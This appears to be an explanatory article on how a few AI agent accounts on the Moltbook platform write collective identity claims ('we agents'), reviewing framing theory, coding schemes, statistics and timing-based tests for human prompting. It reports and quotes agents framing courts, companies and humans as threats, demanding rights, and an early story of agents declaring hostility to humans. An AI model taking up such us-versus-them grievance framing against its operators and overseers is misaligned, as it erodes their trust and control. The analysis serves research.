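# How a few AI agents can spread shared identities and norms through agent populations

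## Frames, collective identity and social platforms for AI agents

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop, with instructions, tools and often stored notes, so that it can act without a prompt for each step. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and can instruct it. Many agents do tasks for their operators, such as writing code or answering customers. Some also post on social platforms where most of the other accounts are agents too, and some of their posts describe what agents as a group have in common, what threatens them and what others owe them. Can a few accounts determine how a whole population of agents describes itself, and the norms that go with that description?

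Since the mid-1980s, sociologists have studied how activists persuade people that an event concerns them as members of a group. Researchers who study agent platforms have borrowed much of the sociologists' vocabulary.

Suppose that a court orders a company to keep complete logs of every conversation its AI agents hold with customers. One agent posts the ruling as news, naming the court, the company and the deadline. Another agent posts that the courts have decided that "we agents" may be watched without limit. The first agent presents the order as a compliance matter, while the second presents it as a wrong done to a group.

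### Frames and how they work

Sociologists would say that the two posts frame the ruling differently. The term comes from Erving Goffman's book *Frame Analysis* (1974), where frames are "schemata of interpretation" that people use to notice, sort and name events. A frame shapes what an audience takes an event to mean and what kind of event they think it is. Readers will compare the logging order with the rules for banks if they see it as record-keeping, or with wiretaps if they see it as surveillance.

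Goffman wrote about how individuals use frames to organise experience. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviews how later researchers applied the idea to protest. In that research, a frame simplifies some part of the world in a way intended to win supporters, gain the sympathy of bystanders and weaken opponents. Benford and Snow distinguish the frame, which participants work out together, from the schema, which is the set of expectations each participant brings. The distinction applies fairly well to AI agents. A language model may already have many stories about mistreated robots to draw on when it joins a platform, but on this account there is no shared frame until agents have put such a story to others in posts and replies.

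Snow and Benford divided the work of framing into three tasks in 1988. Diagnostic framing means naming a problem and saying who is to blame, prognostic framing means proposing a remedy, and motivational framing means giving people a reason to act on it. The post about "we agents" contains only part of a diagnostic frame, with a problem (unlimited watching) and a vague reference to the courts. A fuller version would include a specific target of blame, a demand such as a limit on how long companies may keep the logs, and a reason for agents to press for it now.

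Each step can fail separately. Benford studied the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s and found that peace groups agreed on the danger but quarrelled bitterly over its cause. Some blamed capitalism or the defence industry, while others blamed runaway technology or one of the two superpowers. He also found that activists who stressed the severity and urgency of the threat came to feel less able to do anything about it, and then had to appeal to duty instead. The literature distinguishes consensus mobilisation, which builds agreement about a problem, from action mobilisation, which builds readiness to act on it. A population of AI agents could agree about a problem without being ready to act on it.

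Benford and Snow trace a frame's resonance, or how well it catches on with an audience, to its credibility and salience. A frame is more credible when it is consistent with itself and with what its promoters do, when they can point to evidence in the world, and when the audience trusts the speakers. It is more salient when it concerns something central to the audience's values, fits their daily experience, and agrees with familiar stories from their culture. Promoters of the watched-agent frame can cite a real court order, but the frame would lose credibility if the account promoting it published its own users' conversations. The frame also fits stories familiar to language models, which learned from human writing that rarely presents surveillance as good.

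Benford and Snow present nearly all the items on this list as hypotheses, and they have human audiences in mind. The research also has a problem of circularity, which Benford, one of its founders, pointed out early. In *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective* (1997), he complained that he and his colleagues tended to start from a successful movement, look back at the frames its activists had used, and assume that those frames had caused the success. Studies of failed framings were scarce. In their later review, Benford and Snow concede much the same about contests between rival frames, where saying that the most resonant side won is close to a tautology.

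Factors other than resonance can also decide whether a frame succeeds. Benford and Snow cite a study by Valocchi of the American civil rights movement, which attributed the victory of its "rights" frame to money, the favour of political elites and which organisations the authorities repressed. But Cress and Snow compared 15 organisations of homeless people in eight US cities and identified six combinations of conditions that led to some kind of success. A well-made diagnosis or remedy appeared in more of these combinations than any other condition. This is decent evidence that framing can affect outcomes, though it comes from one small study. Experiments with populations of language models have an advantage here because an experimenter can release both the frame that fails and the one that succeeds while keeping everything else the same.

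### Frame alignment

Frame alignment is the work of linking people's own interpretations to those of a movement. It is unrelated to the alignment of AI with human values. David Snow, Burke Rochford, Steven Worden and Robert Benford introduced the concept in 1986 and distinguished four forms of it.

In frame bridging, a movement connects two compatible but previously unconnected frames. West German campaigners against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund did this with the peace, ecology and women's movements. An agent would do it by linking the logging order to complaints in another forum about operators who wipe their agents' stored notes. Frame amplification makes a value the audience already holds more vivid, often with a slogan. One of Benford and Snow's examples is "We Shall Overcome". For the court ruling, the value might be privacy.

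Frame extension widens a frame to include concerns that matter to potential supporters but were not part of the original cause. The logs also contain what the customers said, so the agent could present the ruling as a threat to humans as well. But extension can lead to internal disputes over purity and turf, as it did in several movements that tried it.

Frame transformation, which replaces an old understanding with a new one, is the form most relevant to whether a few accounts can change how a population of agents describes itself. Agents that have described themselves as software tools would have to start describing themselves as members of a class that a court can wrong. It is also the least researched form, and Benford and Snow found few studies that dealt with it explicitly. Their main example is a Black feminist collective that set out to overturn myths about rape and used FBI statistics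 and social science to make its new account believable.

What people write about AI already contains the ideas needed for such a transformation. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined 57 interviews with AI professionals with computer analysis of about 370,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million posts on Twitter. One of the three main disputes they found is over what an AI system is, with answers ranging from a passive tool to a humanlike "digital mind". They also use the idea of a discursive opportunity structure, meaning whatever makes some claims sound sensible to a group at a given time and others absurd. A post about the rights of agents would have had little such support twenty years ago, but it can now draw on a long-running human debate, so an agent that takes the "digital mind" side may be repeating arguments people have already made.

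### Why framing is held to be the work of a few

In their sociological account, Benford and Snow describe framing as the work of movement organisations or activists. They say much of it is deliberate, with frames created to recruit members or raise money. Most of the people a movement hopes to reach only respond to these frames, by accepting them, ignoring them or arguing with them.

Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, applied this expectation to Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and found that a small set of authors wrote most of the claims about agents as a group. They call such authors frame entrepreneurs and credit the idea to Snow and Benford. This credit is slightly wrong, because the line that Cha and Kim quote from the 1986 paper says that frame alignment "is something accomplished by SMOs" (social movement organisations). The idea of entrepreneurs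 comes from John McCarthy and Mayer Zald, who belonged to a related school and explained movements by the resources they could gather. They wrote of social movement entrepreneurs who take the initiative in organising and sometimes manufacture the grievance as well. The difference matters because an organisation has members, funds and something like a strategy, whereas an entrepreneur on Moltbook may be one account that posts a great deal.

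Cha and Kim draw the analogy with human frame entrepreneurs cautiously. Human frame entrepreneurs usually address people they want to recruit, and nothing in the Moltbook data indicates that the heavy producers there do so. A post also doesn't show whether it was written strategically. A few busy accounts whose prompts or training incline them towards this kind of text would produce the same pattern of posts.

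Research on human movements also questions how much a few people matter. Benford's critique lists "elite bias" among the faults of framing research. Ordinary members sometimes reshape a frame themselves. Babb's study of the American labour movement between 1866 and 1886 found that the rank and file extended the movement's frame until the leaders no longer liked it. Opponents respond with their own frames, and factions within a movement dispute what the problem is. So even where a few actors write nearly all the framing, they do not determine what everyone else comes to believe. Showing that others adopted their frames requires evidence beyond a count of who wrote what.

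### Collective identity as a public claim

In a 2001 review, Francesca Polletta and James Jasper defined collective identity as a person's cognitive, moral and emotional connection with a wider community or category. Researchers can't tell from the word "we" in the second post about the court ruling whether an agent has a collective identity in this sense. They would first have to establish that the agent has emotions or moral attachments, which they can't do from a post. Researchers who study human movements can mostly ignore this difficulty.

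Cha and Kim avoid this problem by treating collective identity as something people do in public. They cite Polletta and Jasper, among others, for this approach, although it leaves out the inner half of the definition just given. In this sense, a collective identity exists when actors make statements about a "we" that differs from some "they", tie the "we" to shared interests, and do so in a form that an audience can recognise. Researchers can observe all of this in text, but their findings are then limited to text. A thousand posts that begin "we agents" are evidence of a way of writing, which may come from the underlying language model more than from any community.

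An identity claim, then, is a public statement about what AI agents are, share, face or deserve as a group. To count such claims Cha and Kim wrote a coding scheme with four yes-or-no criteria:

- identification: the post names AI agents as a group, as in "we agents";
- commonality: it says that agents share some circumstance, fate or experience;
- boundary: it sets agents apart from others, such as humans, AI companies or courts;
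- normative content: it says what others owe agents, what threatens agents or what agents must do.

A post makes a strong claim if it meets the first criterion and at least two of the other three. Greetings, role-play and exchanges between one agent and its own user do not count. The plain news report of the logging order meets none of the criteria. The other post names agents as a group, describes them as sharing a common fate and presents the ruling as a threat to them. It therefore makes a strong claim, even if a strict reader doubts that it draws a clear line between agents and courts.

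Among the posts that Cha and Kim studied, 26.7 per cent of those about law and governance drew a boundary between agents and someone else, most often an AI company, a regulator or just "humans". Only 5 per cent of posts that reported no outside event did so. Two language models coded the posts and agreed only moderately on what counts as a boundary, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, though the gap between them is wide.

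Identity claims are easily confused with conventions and norms, but the three need different kinds of evidence. A convention is a regularity that agents follow because others follow it. If agents on a platform began to call orders like the one in the example "glass rulings", each would have reason to use the name only as long as the rest did. A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a group ought to behave, for instance that an agent should not pass on the logs of another agent's conversations. It can survive many breaches if the others still treat them as breaches. An identity claim, such as "we agents are watched", describes a group, and it can spread through a whole platform without changing how any agent behaves. An experiment in which a few agents change a population's name for something therefore does not show that a few agents could change what the population thinks agents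 deserve.

### Moltbook and its agents

Most of the evidence about identity claims among agents comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026 and was bought by Meta in March. Chirper.ai had already offered a social network for AI characters, but Moltbook drew far more attention from researchers. Its layout resembles Reddit's. Accounts post in topical forums called submolts, of which there were about 800 in spring 2026, and they comment, vote and follow one another. The accounts include chatbots, role-playing characters, groups of agents built for practical use, and agents that gather material from several submolts and repost it.

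The agent that wrote the post about "we agents" has a file of instructions from its operator, perhaps with a name, a manner and a few interests, and a file of its own notes from earlier sessions. At set times a scheduler starts the agent's program, which loads both files into the model's context (the text the model works from) and fetches recent posts from the platform. One of these is a report of the court ruling that another agent copied from a news site. The model writes a post about the ruling, and a software tool sends it to a submolt. Other agents may come across the post when their own schedulers start them, and they may reply or vote. Before its session ends, the first agent may save a line about what it wrote and how others responded. The program then stops until its next scheduled start.

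Nothing in this cycle retrains the model, so whatever lasts from one session to the next is stored in the files or on the platform. The words "we agents" could have come from the operator's instructions, the saved notes, a post the model had just read, or habits it acquired in training, and the post would look the same in each case. It would also look the same if a person had typed it, and there is dispute about how much of Moltbook people write or dictate. The company describes the platform as meant for agents, but Cha and Kim could not verify that every account is an agent.

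The size of Moltbook's agent population depends heavily on whether one counts registered accounts or accounts that post. Moltbook had about 2.9 million registered accounts in April 2026. Cha and Kim collected the posts from 19 April to 3 May and found 3,479 distinct authors, or about one for every 830 registrations. The true number of active agents could be much higher, because some accounts may post too rarely to appear in so short a window and others may only read or vote. It is still far below the registered figure, and these data don't support claims about what "millions of agents" believe or say on Moltbook.

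Those 3,479 authors wrote 202,213 posts, which drew 497,099 comments. Half of them wrote seven posts or fewer. The busiest account wrote 6,384, an average of one every 3.4 minutes for fifteen days. The most active tenth, about 350 accounts, wrote 78 per cent of all posts, so an agent that fetches the newest posts will mostly be reading theirs.

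## Who writes the claims about agents as a group

The accounts that post most on Moltbook are not necessarily the ones that write about agents as a group. An account can publish thousands of market reports without ever writing "we agents". Cha and Kim therefore looked for identity claims directly, mainly in posts about news, to see whether outside events lead agents to make such claims, as the court order did in the earlier example.

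### Finding and coding the claims

Before the analysis, Cha and Kim registered a prediction that posts about three kinds of event would contain more strong claims than ordinary posts. The three were legal and governance events, such as a regulator's announcement; security threats; and "status recognition", their term for events that concern the standing of AI systems, such as the release of a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models).

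They used a list of keywords, revised twice during the study, to pick out posts about such events from the 202,213 posts in their fifteen-day window. They had planned to compare these with posts about general news, but fewer than 15 per cent of the posts that the keywords found for that group belonged in it. They instead used a random sample of 300 posts that the keywords had not picked out, from the same submolts and days as the event posts. In all, a language model coded 1,706 units, and the main comparison uses 1,362 posts by 227 authors.

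Apart from their subject, event posts tend to be longer than control posts and are more likely to contain a link or name a recognised organisation or product, because the keyword filter relied on these features. Cha and Kim did not match the controls on any of these features. A longer post has more room for a remark about agents, so length may explain part of the difference between the groups.

For each post the coding model answered the rubric's four questions with 1 for yes or 0 for no. With A for identification, B for commonality, C for boundary and D for normative content, the rule for a strong claim is

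A = 1 and B + C + D ≥ 2.

Suppose an agent responds to a new benchmark by posting, "We agents all sit tests and never see them marked. The companies that write the tests should have to show us our results." The post names agents as a group (A = 1), describes a circumstance they share (B = 1), sets them against the companies (C = 1), and says what those companies owe them (D = 1). B, C and D add up to 3, so this is a strong claim. If the agent had posted only the first sentence, the sum would probably be 1, which is too low for a strong claim. If it had written "I never see my tests marked", A would be 0 and the other scores would make no difference.

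Real posts are often harder to code. *Autoreflection* (2026) quotes one from 29 January, in the platform's first days, by an agent called Clawdzilla: "We are language in, language out." The post adds that agents have no body language or pheromone trails, only words and votes, and it compares agents collectively to ant colonies, flocks and markets. The quoted lines describe a group with a shared condition but make no claim about what anyone owes agents. Whether the post makes a strong claim therefore depends on whether it draws a boundary between agents and others. Coders might disagree about whether the remark about body language separates agents from animals or is plain description.

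Such disagreements were common. A second language model coded a sample of 100 posts, and Cha and Kim measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.72 for identification and 0.70 for commonality, but only 0.52 for boundary and 0.41 for normative content. For the strong claim, which combines all four answers, it was 0.37. The second model was much stricter and confirmed only 19 of 50 posts that the first had marked as strong claims. At that rate, it would confirm about 30 of the 78 strong claims in the main comparison.

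Two models, one from Anthropic and one from the Qwen family, coded the sample, and no human did. Both models had learned from text that contains a lot of discussion of AI safety, so they could make the same mistakes. Measuring how often they agreed would not reveal those mistakes.

The evidence on identification is stronger. Cha and Kim's rates imply that about 101 of the 1,362 posts named agents as a group, and 78 of those also met the stricter standard. So most posts that name agents as a group also include a claim about what agents share, whom they differ from or what they deserve.

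### Legal news and the weight of one author

Posts about legal events contained strong claims almost four times as often as the controls did. The rates for posts about the other two kinds of event were much closer to the control rate.

| Subject of the post | Posts | Strong claims | Rate | Authors with a strong claim | Share written by the top author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal or governance event | 236 | 28 | 11.9% | 9 of 57 | 46% |
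| Security threat | 465 | 20 | 4.3% | 12 of 75 | 25% |
| Recognition of AI systems | 361 | 21 | 5.8% | 8 of 77 | 29% |
| No outside event (controls) | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 6 of 83 | 33% |

Cha and Kim express the difference as an odds ratio. Of the legal posts, 28 contained a strong claim and 208 did not, which gives odds of 0.135. Of the controls, 9 did and 291 did not, which gives odds of 0.031. The ratio of the two is 4.35. By Fisher's exact test, a gap this large would arise about once in ten thousand times if legal posts were no likelier than controls to contain a strong claim. The odds ratio was 2.00 for recognition events (p = 0.093) and 1.45 for security threats (p = 0.44), and neither differs clearly from 1.

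The legal result doesn't depend much on the less reliable parts of the rubric. The odds ratio is still about 3.6 when every post that names agents as a group is counted, regardless of what else it says. In the sample of 100, legal posts also ranked above the controls under the second coder's stricter labels, with an odds ratio of 3.00, compared with 5.90 under the first coder's. But with so few posts, the stricter figure could be due to chance (p = 0.097), and recognition events had a higher ratio than legal posts under those labels.

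A more serious problem is that Fisher's test treats each post as a separate piece of evidence, but one agent wrote 13 of the 28 strong claims about legal events. Because those posts were written from the same file of instructions, they are mostly evidence about that agent. Removing just those 13 posts changes the odds to 15 to 208 and lowers the odds ratio to about 2.3. This calculation is not Cha and Kim's, and it is crude because it leaves in anything else the same agent wrote.

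Cha and Kim used regression to address the problem. Their first model adjusts for features of the author and the post, and widens the margin of error because posts by the same author resemble one another. It gives a coefficient of 0.71 for legal events, equivalent to an odds ratio of about 2.0, with p = 0.21. The unadjusted odds ratio of 4.35 corresponds to a coefficient of 1.47, about twice as large. Grouping posts by author affects only the margin of error, so the drop must come from adjusting for author and post features. Legal posts evidently differ from the controls in ways that are associated with strong claims whatever the subject.

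The estimate they trust most comes from Firth's logistic regression, which corrects a bias that appears when the outcome is rare. The coefficient is 0.68 (p = 0.11), again an odds ratio of about 2.0. These numbers imply a 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio of roughly 0.9 to 4.5, so the data are consistent both with no effect and with an effect as large as the unadjusted one. Even this interval is probably too narrow, as Cha and Kim point out, because the Firth model doesn't account for the similarity between posts by the same author.

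Another model compares posts only with others in the same submolt and gives a coefficient of 3.12, or an odds ratio of more than 20 (p = 0.12). Cha and Kim conclude from it that most of the legal effect comes from differences between submolts. That is hard to follow, because a comparison within submolts should then lower the estimate, and here the estimate rose. The model could also use only 16 of 95 submolts, and a single general forum supplied 47 of its 76 strong claims. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.5 to over 1,000, so the model can't show whether the effect lies between submolts or within them.

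None of these models compares an author's posts about legal events with the same author's other posts. That comparison would come closest to answering the original question of whether an event changes what an agent writes. It would need more authors than Cha and Kim had, because only authors who sometimes make strong claims and sometimes don't can contribute to it. The finding rests on nine authors, so it doesn't establish that legal news prompts agents across Moltbook to write about agents as a group, though it may well prompt some to do so.

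### Twenty-six authors

Across all four groups of posts, 26 of the 227 authors made at least one strong claim. The top two wrote 44 per cent of the claims, the top five wrote 62 per cent and the top ten wrote 78 per cent. These shares imply that the top two wrote 17 claims each, nine others wrote between two and six each, and the remaining 15 wrote one each.

Cha and Kim also report a Gini coefficient of 0.946, on a scale from 0, when everyone contributes equally, to nearly 1, when one author contributes everything. It is this high mainly because it includes the 201 authors who made no strong claim. Among the 26 who did, it is about 0.53. The number of authors is a little uncertain, because Cha and Kim mention about 600 clusters when discussing their regressions, which doesn't fit with 227 authors if each author is one cluster. If there were 600 authors, those 26 would be about 4 per cent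 of them instead of 11.

A few people write most of almost anything online, so the concentration of these claims should be compared with what chance would produce. Cha and Kim did not make this comparison, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how many authors would share the 78 claims if the claims fell on posts at random. Suppose first that all 227 authors are equally likely to write each claim. The chance that a given author writes none of the 78 is (226/227)<sup>78</sup>, or about 0.71. About 29 per cent of the authors, or 66 people or programs, would then write at least one claim, far more than the 26 who did.

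That yardstick is unfair because authors who post more have more chances to make a claim. If the busiest tenth of the 227 authors wrote 78 per cent of the posts, as on Moltbook as a whole, those 23 would each have written about 3.4 per cent on average and would have a 93 per cent chance of making at least one claim. The other 204 would each have written about 0.1 per cent and would have an 8 per cent chance. The expected number of authors with at least one claim would then be 38. Posting is also uneven within both groups, and a long-tailed curve that fits the platform's median of seven posts and mean of 58 lowers the expected number to a little over 30.

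So unequal posting accounts for most of the difference between 66 and 26. It explains the top two authors less well. To write 17 claims each by chance, they would each need about 22 per cent of the coded posts, or nearly 300, but the busiest account on the platform wrote 3.2 per cent of all posts. Posting could be more unequal in the coded sample than on the platform, for instance if two accounts reposted every item of AI news. Counting the coded posts per author would show whether it is. If it isn't, these two authors make strong claims much more readily than others who post as much.

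Another reason not to take 26 as the number of agents on Moltbook who write this way is that far more may do so in ordinary posts. Three per cent of the control posts contained a strong claim. If that rate held for all 202,213 posts, agents made about 6,000 strong claims in the fifteen days, though sampling error alone allows anything from about 3,000 to 11,000. The controls came from submolts and days with event posts, so they don't represent the platform exactly, and a stricter coder would find fewer claims. Even so, the 78 claims that Cha and Kim analysed must be a small part of the total, and 69 of them came from posts about news. The other nine came from six authors of control posts, too few to show whether a handful of authors also make most of the claims in ordinary posts.

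Other talk about groups on Moltbook comes from a much wider set of authors. In *How Agents Represent Humans*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) studied general claims that agents make about people, such as "Humans crave attention." They found 10,943 sentences of this kind in an archive of 1.08 million posts by about 103,000 agents, exported on 9 April. The most prolific author wrote 2.9 per cent of the sentences, and the top ten wrote 14.3 per cent. For negative judgements of human competence alone, the top ten wrote no more than 17.1 per cent.

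Xu and colleagues also calculated an effective number of authors, meaning the number of equally productive authors who would give the same concentration. It was 251 for all their sentences, compared with about nine for Cha and Kim's strong claims. A smaller sample lowers the effective number, but not enough to explain the gap, since 78 sentences drawn at random from the larger study would still give about 60.

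The coding in this second study is also more reliable. Three undergraduates independently labelled 280 items, and the language model agreed with their majority 90 per cent of the time on whether a sentence made a general claim about humans (kappa 0.63). However, the two studies cover different periods and count different things. A sentence about what humans are like needs no "we" and no demand, so an agent could write one in passing while discussing why a person should check its work. Strong claims must combine several elements, and perhaps only agents with a particular persona or set of instructions produce them regularly. Even 251 effective authors is a small number compared with 103,000 agents, but it means that a few accounts do not supply all the material from which agents on Moltbook could form a picture of "us" and "them".

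Cha and Kim had no human comparison, which they call the most important limit on how far their results generalize. Without one, we can't tell whether identity claims come from a smaller share of authors among agents than among people. Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, compared overall posting in five Moltbook communities and the Reddit communities of the same names over two weeks in January and February. Posting was more concentrated on Moltbook, where the top 1 per cent of authors wrote 47.7 per cent of the material, against 13.5 per cent on Reddit. The Gini coefficient for posts and comments per author was 0.84 on Moltbook and 0.47 on Reddit.

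Reddit may be unusually equal for a human platform. *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (2026) reports strong concentration on several human platforms, most of all on X and Gab, and finds that the concentration varies little by topic. A few authors could therefore dominate identity claims on a human platform too.

Goyal and colleagues also found that forms of "we" made up about 1 per cent of the words in agents' posts, twice the share in the matched Reddit posts, while "I" was far less common than on Reddit. The differences in language persisted when they limited how much any one author could contribute, so the busiest accounts are not the only ones writing "we". However, their count includes every "we", even one that refers to an agent and its operator fixing a bug together. Many agents write "we", but as far as Cha and Kim's sample shows, few use it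 to make claims about agents as a class.

### What the claims say

Cha and Kim also recorded the subjects of each strong claim. A claim could have several, so the rows below add up to more than the number of claims.

| Event | Strong claims | Threat | Governance | Status | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal or governance | 28 | 22 | 23 | 19 | 17 |
| Security threat | 20 | 20 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
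| Recognition | 21 | 19 | 9 | 12 | 7 |
| None (controls) | 9 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The researchers had predicted that claims about security events would mention threats, and all 20 did, compared with five of the nine controls. This was the only one of their three registered predictions about subject matter that held up (p = 0.015 after correction for testing three). The result is unsurprising, since the news itself was about a threat, but the agents added the reference to the group. Where they might have warned readers about faulty software, they presented it as a danger to agents. The 20 claims came from 12 authors, so they depend less on one or two accounts than the legal claims do.

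For legal events, Cha and Kim expected talk of rights and governance. Both topics appeared more often than among the controls, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They estimate that a proper test would need more than 80 legal strong claims.

Cha and Kim predicted that posts about recognition events, such as benchmark news, would dwell on the standing of agents. The prediction failed, since 12 of the 21 strong claims did so, a slightly lower share than among the controls. But 19 of the 21 described a threat. For example, the agent in the invented post above complained about the companies when it could have celebrated a good test result on behalf of all agents.

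Cha and Kim connect this with research on human groups, where people may see a comparison with others as a threat to what makes their own group distinctive. The evidence for such a pattern among agents is weak. The uncorrected p-value is 0.049, and among a dozen comparisons there is nearly an even chance that at least one will look that strong by luck. Only eight authors wrote the 21 claims, and five of them wrote more than one, so the pattern may come from their habits. It may also come from the models that coded the posts, because a model trained on many warnings about what benchmark results mean for AI safety may find a threat where a human reader would not.

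Threat is the most common subject overall, appearing in 66 of the 78 strong claims, while rights appear in 29. In Benford and Snow's terms, these posts contain a good deal of diagnosis. The list of subjects doesn't show whether they also propose remedies or call on agents to act, because a claim coded under "rights" could demand a specific change or merely complain that agents have no rights.

### Replies to the claims

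Cha and Kim expected that if a few authors influence everyone else, their posts would attract attention, but they found no sign of this. Posts about outside events drew between 27 and 60 per cent more comments than the controls, after Cha and Kim adjusted for features of the author and the post. The estimated difference for posts that made a strong claim was about minus 1 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly 14 per cent either way. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, though a modest one could have gone undetected. Agents seem to have responded to the news in a post and not to its remarks about agents as a group. The result was the same when Cha and Kim left out the accounts that post most.

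Earlier data from Moltbook appear to show the opposite. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) analysed posts from the platform's first seventeen days and reported that philosophical and identity-oriented themes had unusually high average engagement compared with larger technical themes. But it sorted posts into themes only after discarding those with 50 comments or fewer, which left 4,943 out of 228,684. Its averages therefore compare only very popular posts, and they can't show whether an ordinary post about identity attracts more replies than an ordinary technical one. A theme is also broader than a strong claim. An agent that wonders whether it survives the loss of its notes is writing about identity, but may say nothing about what other agents share or deserve. Interest could also have faded, since Cha and Kim's data begin more than two months after these end.

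The number of comments is a poor measure of influence. An agent can comment on a claim to mock it, or repeat the claim elsewhere without commenting. Cha and Kim did not classify the comments as agreeing or disagreeing. They also planned to follow distinctive phrases from one submolt to others and built an index of phrases, but they did not carry out the analysis. Their April study tracks repeated phrases on Moltbook, but not the phrases in these claims. The two agents who wrote 17 strong claims each may therefore have changed how hundreds of agents describe themselves, or no other agent may have repeated their claims.

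## Whether the claims come from agents, their operators or the underlying model

The two accounts that wrote 17 strong claims each may have done so for quite different reasons. At least four explanations would fit a post that begins "We agents are watched without limit":

- The agent took this course itself. Its operator's instructions don't mention the subject, and the model arrived at the sentence from its notes and the posts it had just read.
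- The operator asked for it, by dictating the sentence or by telling the agent to write about the rights of agents.
- The model has a habit of writing this way, and any copy of it would do much the same on a forum for agents.
- One operator runs several accounts, so that a single person's campaign looks like a common opinion.

A claim can come from more than one of these sources at once. For instance, an operator's instruction to "be interesting" may bring out a habit the model already has. Distinguishing between each pair of sources requires a different test.

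| Explanations to separate | Useful observation |
|---|---|
| Agent's own course or operator's prompt | Run the agent many times with the same notes and posts but without the operator's instructions on the subject, and see whether the claim disappears |
| Agent's own course or model habit | Start fresh copies of the model with no notes or history, and see whether they write it too |
| Operator's prompt or model habit | Change the model but keep the instructions, then do the reverse |
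| Agent's own course or several accounts under one operator | Look for shared owners, shared instructions and accounts that post in step |
| Operator's prompt or several accounts under one operator | Count the operators behind the accounts that make the claim |
| Model habit or several accounts under one operator | See whether agents with unconnected operators but the same model make the claim |

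Outsiders can seldom run these tests, because most of them require the agent's files. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that nobody can tell from a single post whether an agent acted on its own, because an operator could have told it to write the same thing in the same submolt at the same time, and readers would not see the instruction. They allow a partial exception when an agent responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could read the news and type. The operator probably did not direct that post, though a slow response proves nothing. Even a fast response is evidence only against a live instruction, since the operator could have told the agent weeks earlier to treat every court ruling as an attack on agents.

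### Timing as a sign of human prompting

In Moltbook's first days, agents appeared to develop consciousness, start a religion and declare hostility to humans. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to investigate whether people were responsible for this behaviour. The data cover 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 accounts up to 10 February.

Many agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program with a scheduler called the heartbeat. It wakes the agent at set intervals, and Moltbook's instructions set a minimum of four hours. An agent left to its schedule should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while a person who tells it to post immediately adds a post at an odd time. Li measured the unevenness with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

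CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ mean gap.

An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0 for the intervals between its posts. Suppose it makes five scheduled posts over 16 hours, and just after the third its operator prompts three more, six minutes apart. The CoV rises to about 0.8. Li classified only the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, and left out comments because agents can reply to a mention outside their schedule.

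| CoV | Li's interpretation | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Ambiguous | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

Li then searched by keyword for the earliest post in each of six stories that had spread widely, and looked up its author's class. A security breach forced the platform offline on 31 January, and operators had to reconnect their agents afterwards. Li expected stories that depended on constant prompting to decline after the restart.

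| Story | First author's timing | Fall in share of posts | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.53-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.88-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.48-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Ambiguous | 7.22-fold | Human-seeded |
| "My human" | Unknown | 3.93-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.55-fold | Mixed |

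Li concluded that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven" and stressed that none began with a clearly regular account. But only four of the stories' first authors were classified, and regular accounts are uncommon, so four authors picked at random would include no regular one about half the time (0.847<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.51).

The rule for the verdicts also favours human origins. Li called a story human-seeded if its first author had a CoV above 1 or if its share of posts fell by more than half, and the rule has no verdict for a story that agents started themselves. A story can also fade because agents or their operators lose interest. Three of the four stories that Li called human-seeded declined less than the phrase "my human", which Li traces to Moltbook's own instructions.

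### What irregular timing can and cannot prove

Software can produce irregular timing without a person. OpenClaw wakes the agent, but the model may then skip posting. If it posts at each wake-up with probability *p*, independently of the others, the gaps between posts follow a geometric distribution and the CoV is √(1 − *p*). An agent that skips more than a quarter of its wake-ups therefore falls outside Li's autonomous class. Such skipping is probably common. Agents questioned for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), a study of how operators keep their agents' output novel, described the platform's posting limit as "a maximum, not a target" and wrote that most of their drafts never appear.

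Posting in bursts has a larger effect. An agent that wakes every four hours and publishes three posts a minute apart has a CoV of 1.4, which puts it among the human-influenced accounts. An agent that posts every four hours for 40 hours, loses its connection for 44 hours and then resumes the same schedule for another 40 hours also has a CoV of 1.4. Li doesn't mention removing the shutdown from the gaps between posts. If it was included, that may partly explain why only 15.3 per cent of authors looked autonomous over the whole fortnight, compared with 39.3 per cent between 7 and 10 February, well after the restart.

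Some accounts with irregular timing are plainly automated. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of the most active accounts and found irregular timing in 99, although many acted more than once a minute. The busiest had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions. Unlike Li's figures, these include comments. *Autoreflection* reports that an account called Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, so software must have sent the comments. Dominus was apparently also the account behind Li's first "consciousness" post, but a person could still have prompted that post.

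People can also disturb an agent's timing without changing what it writes. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook every 20 minutes. When a session hit a server or platform limit, they restarted it by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. Li's method could count such restarts as human influence.

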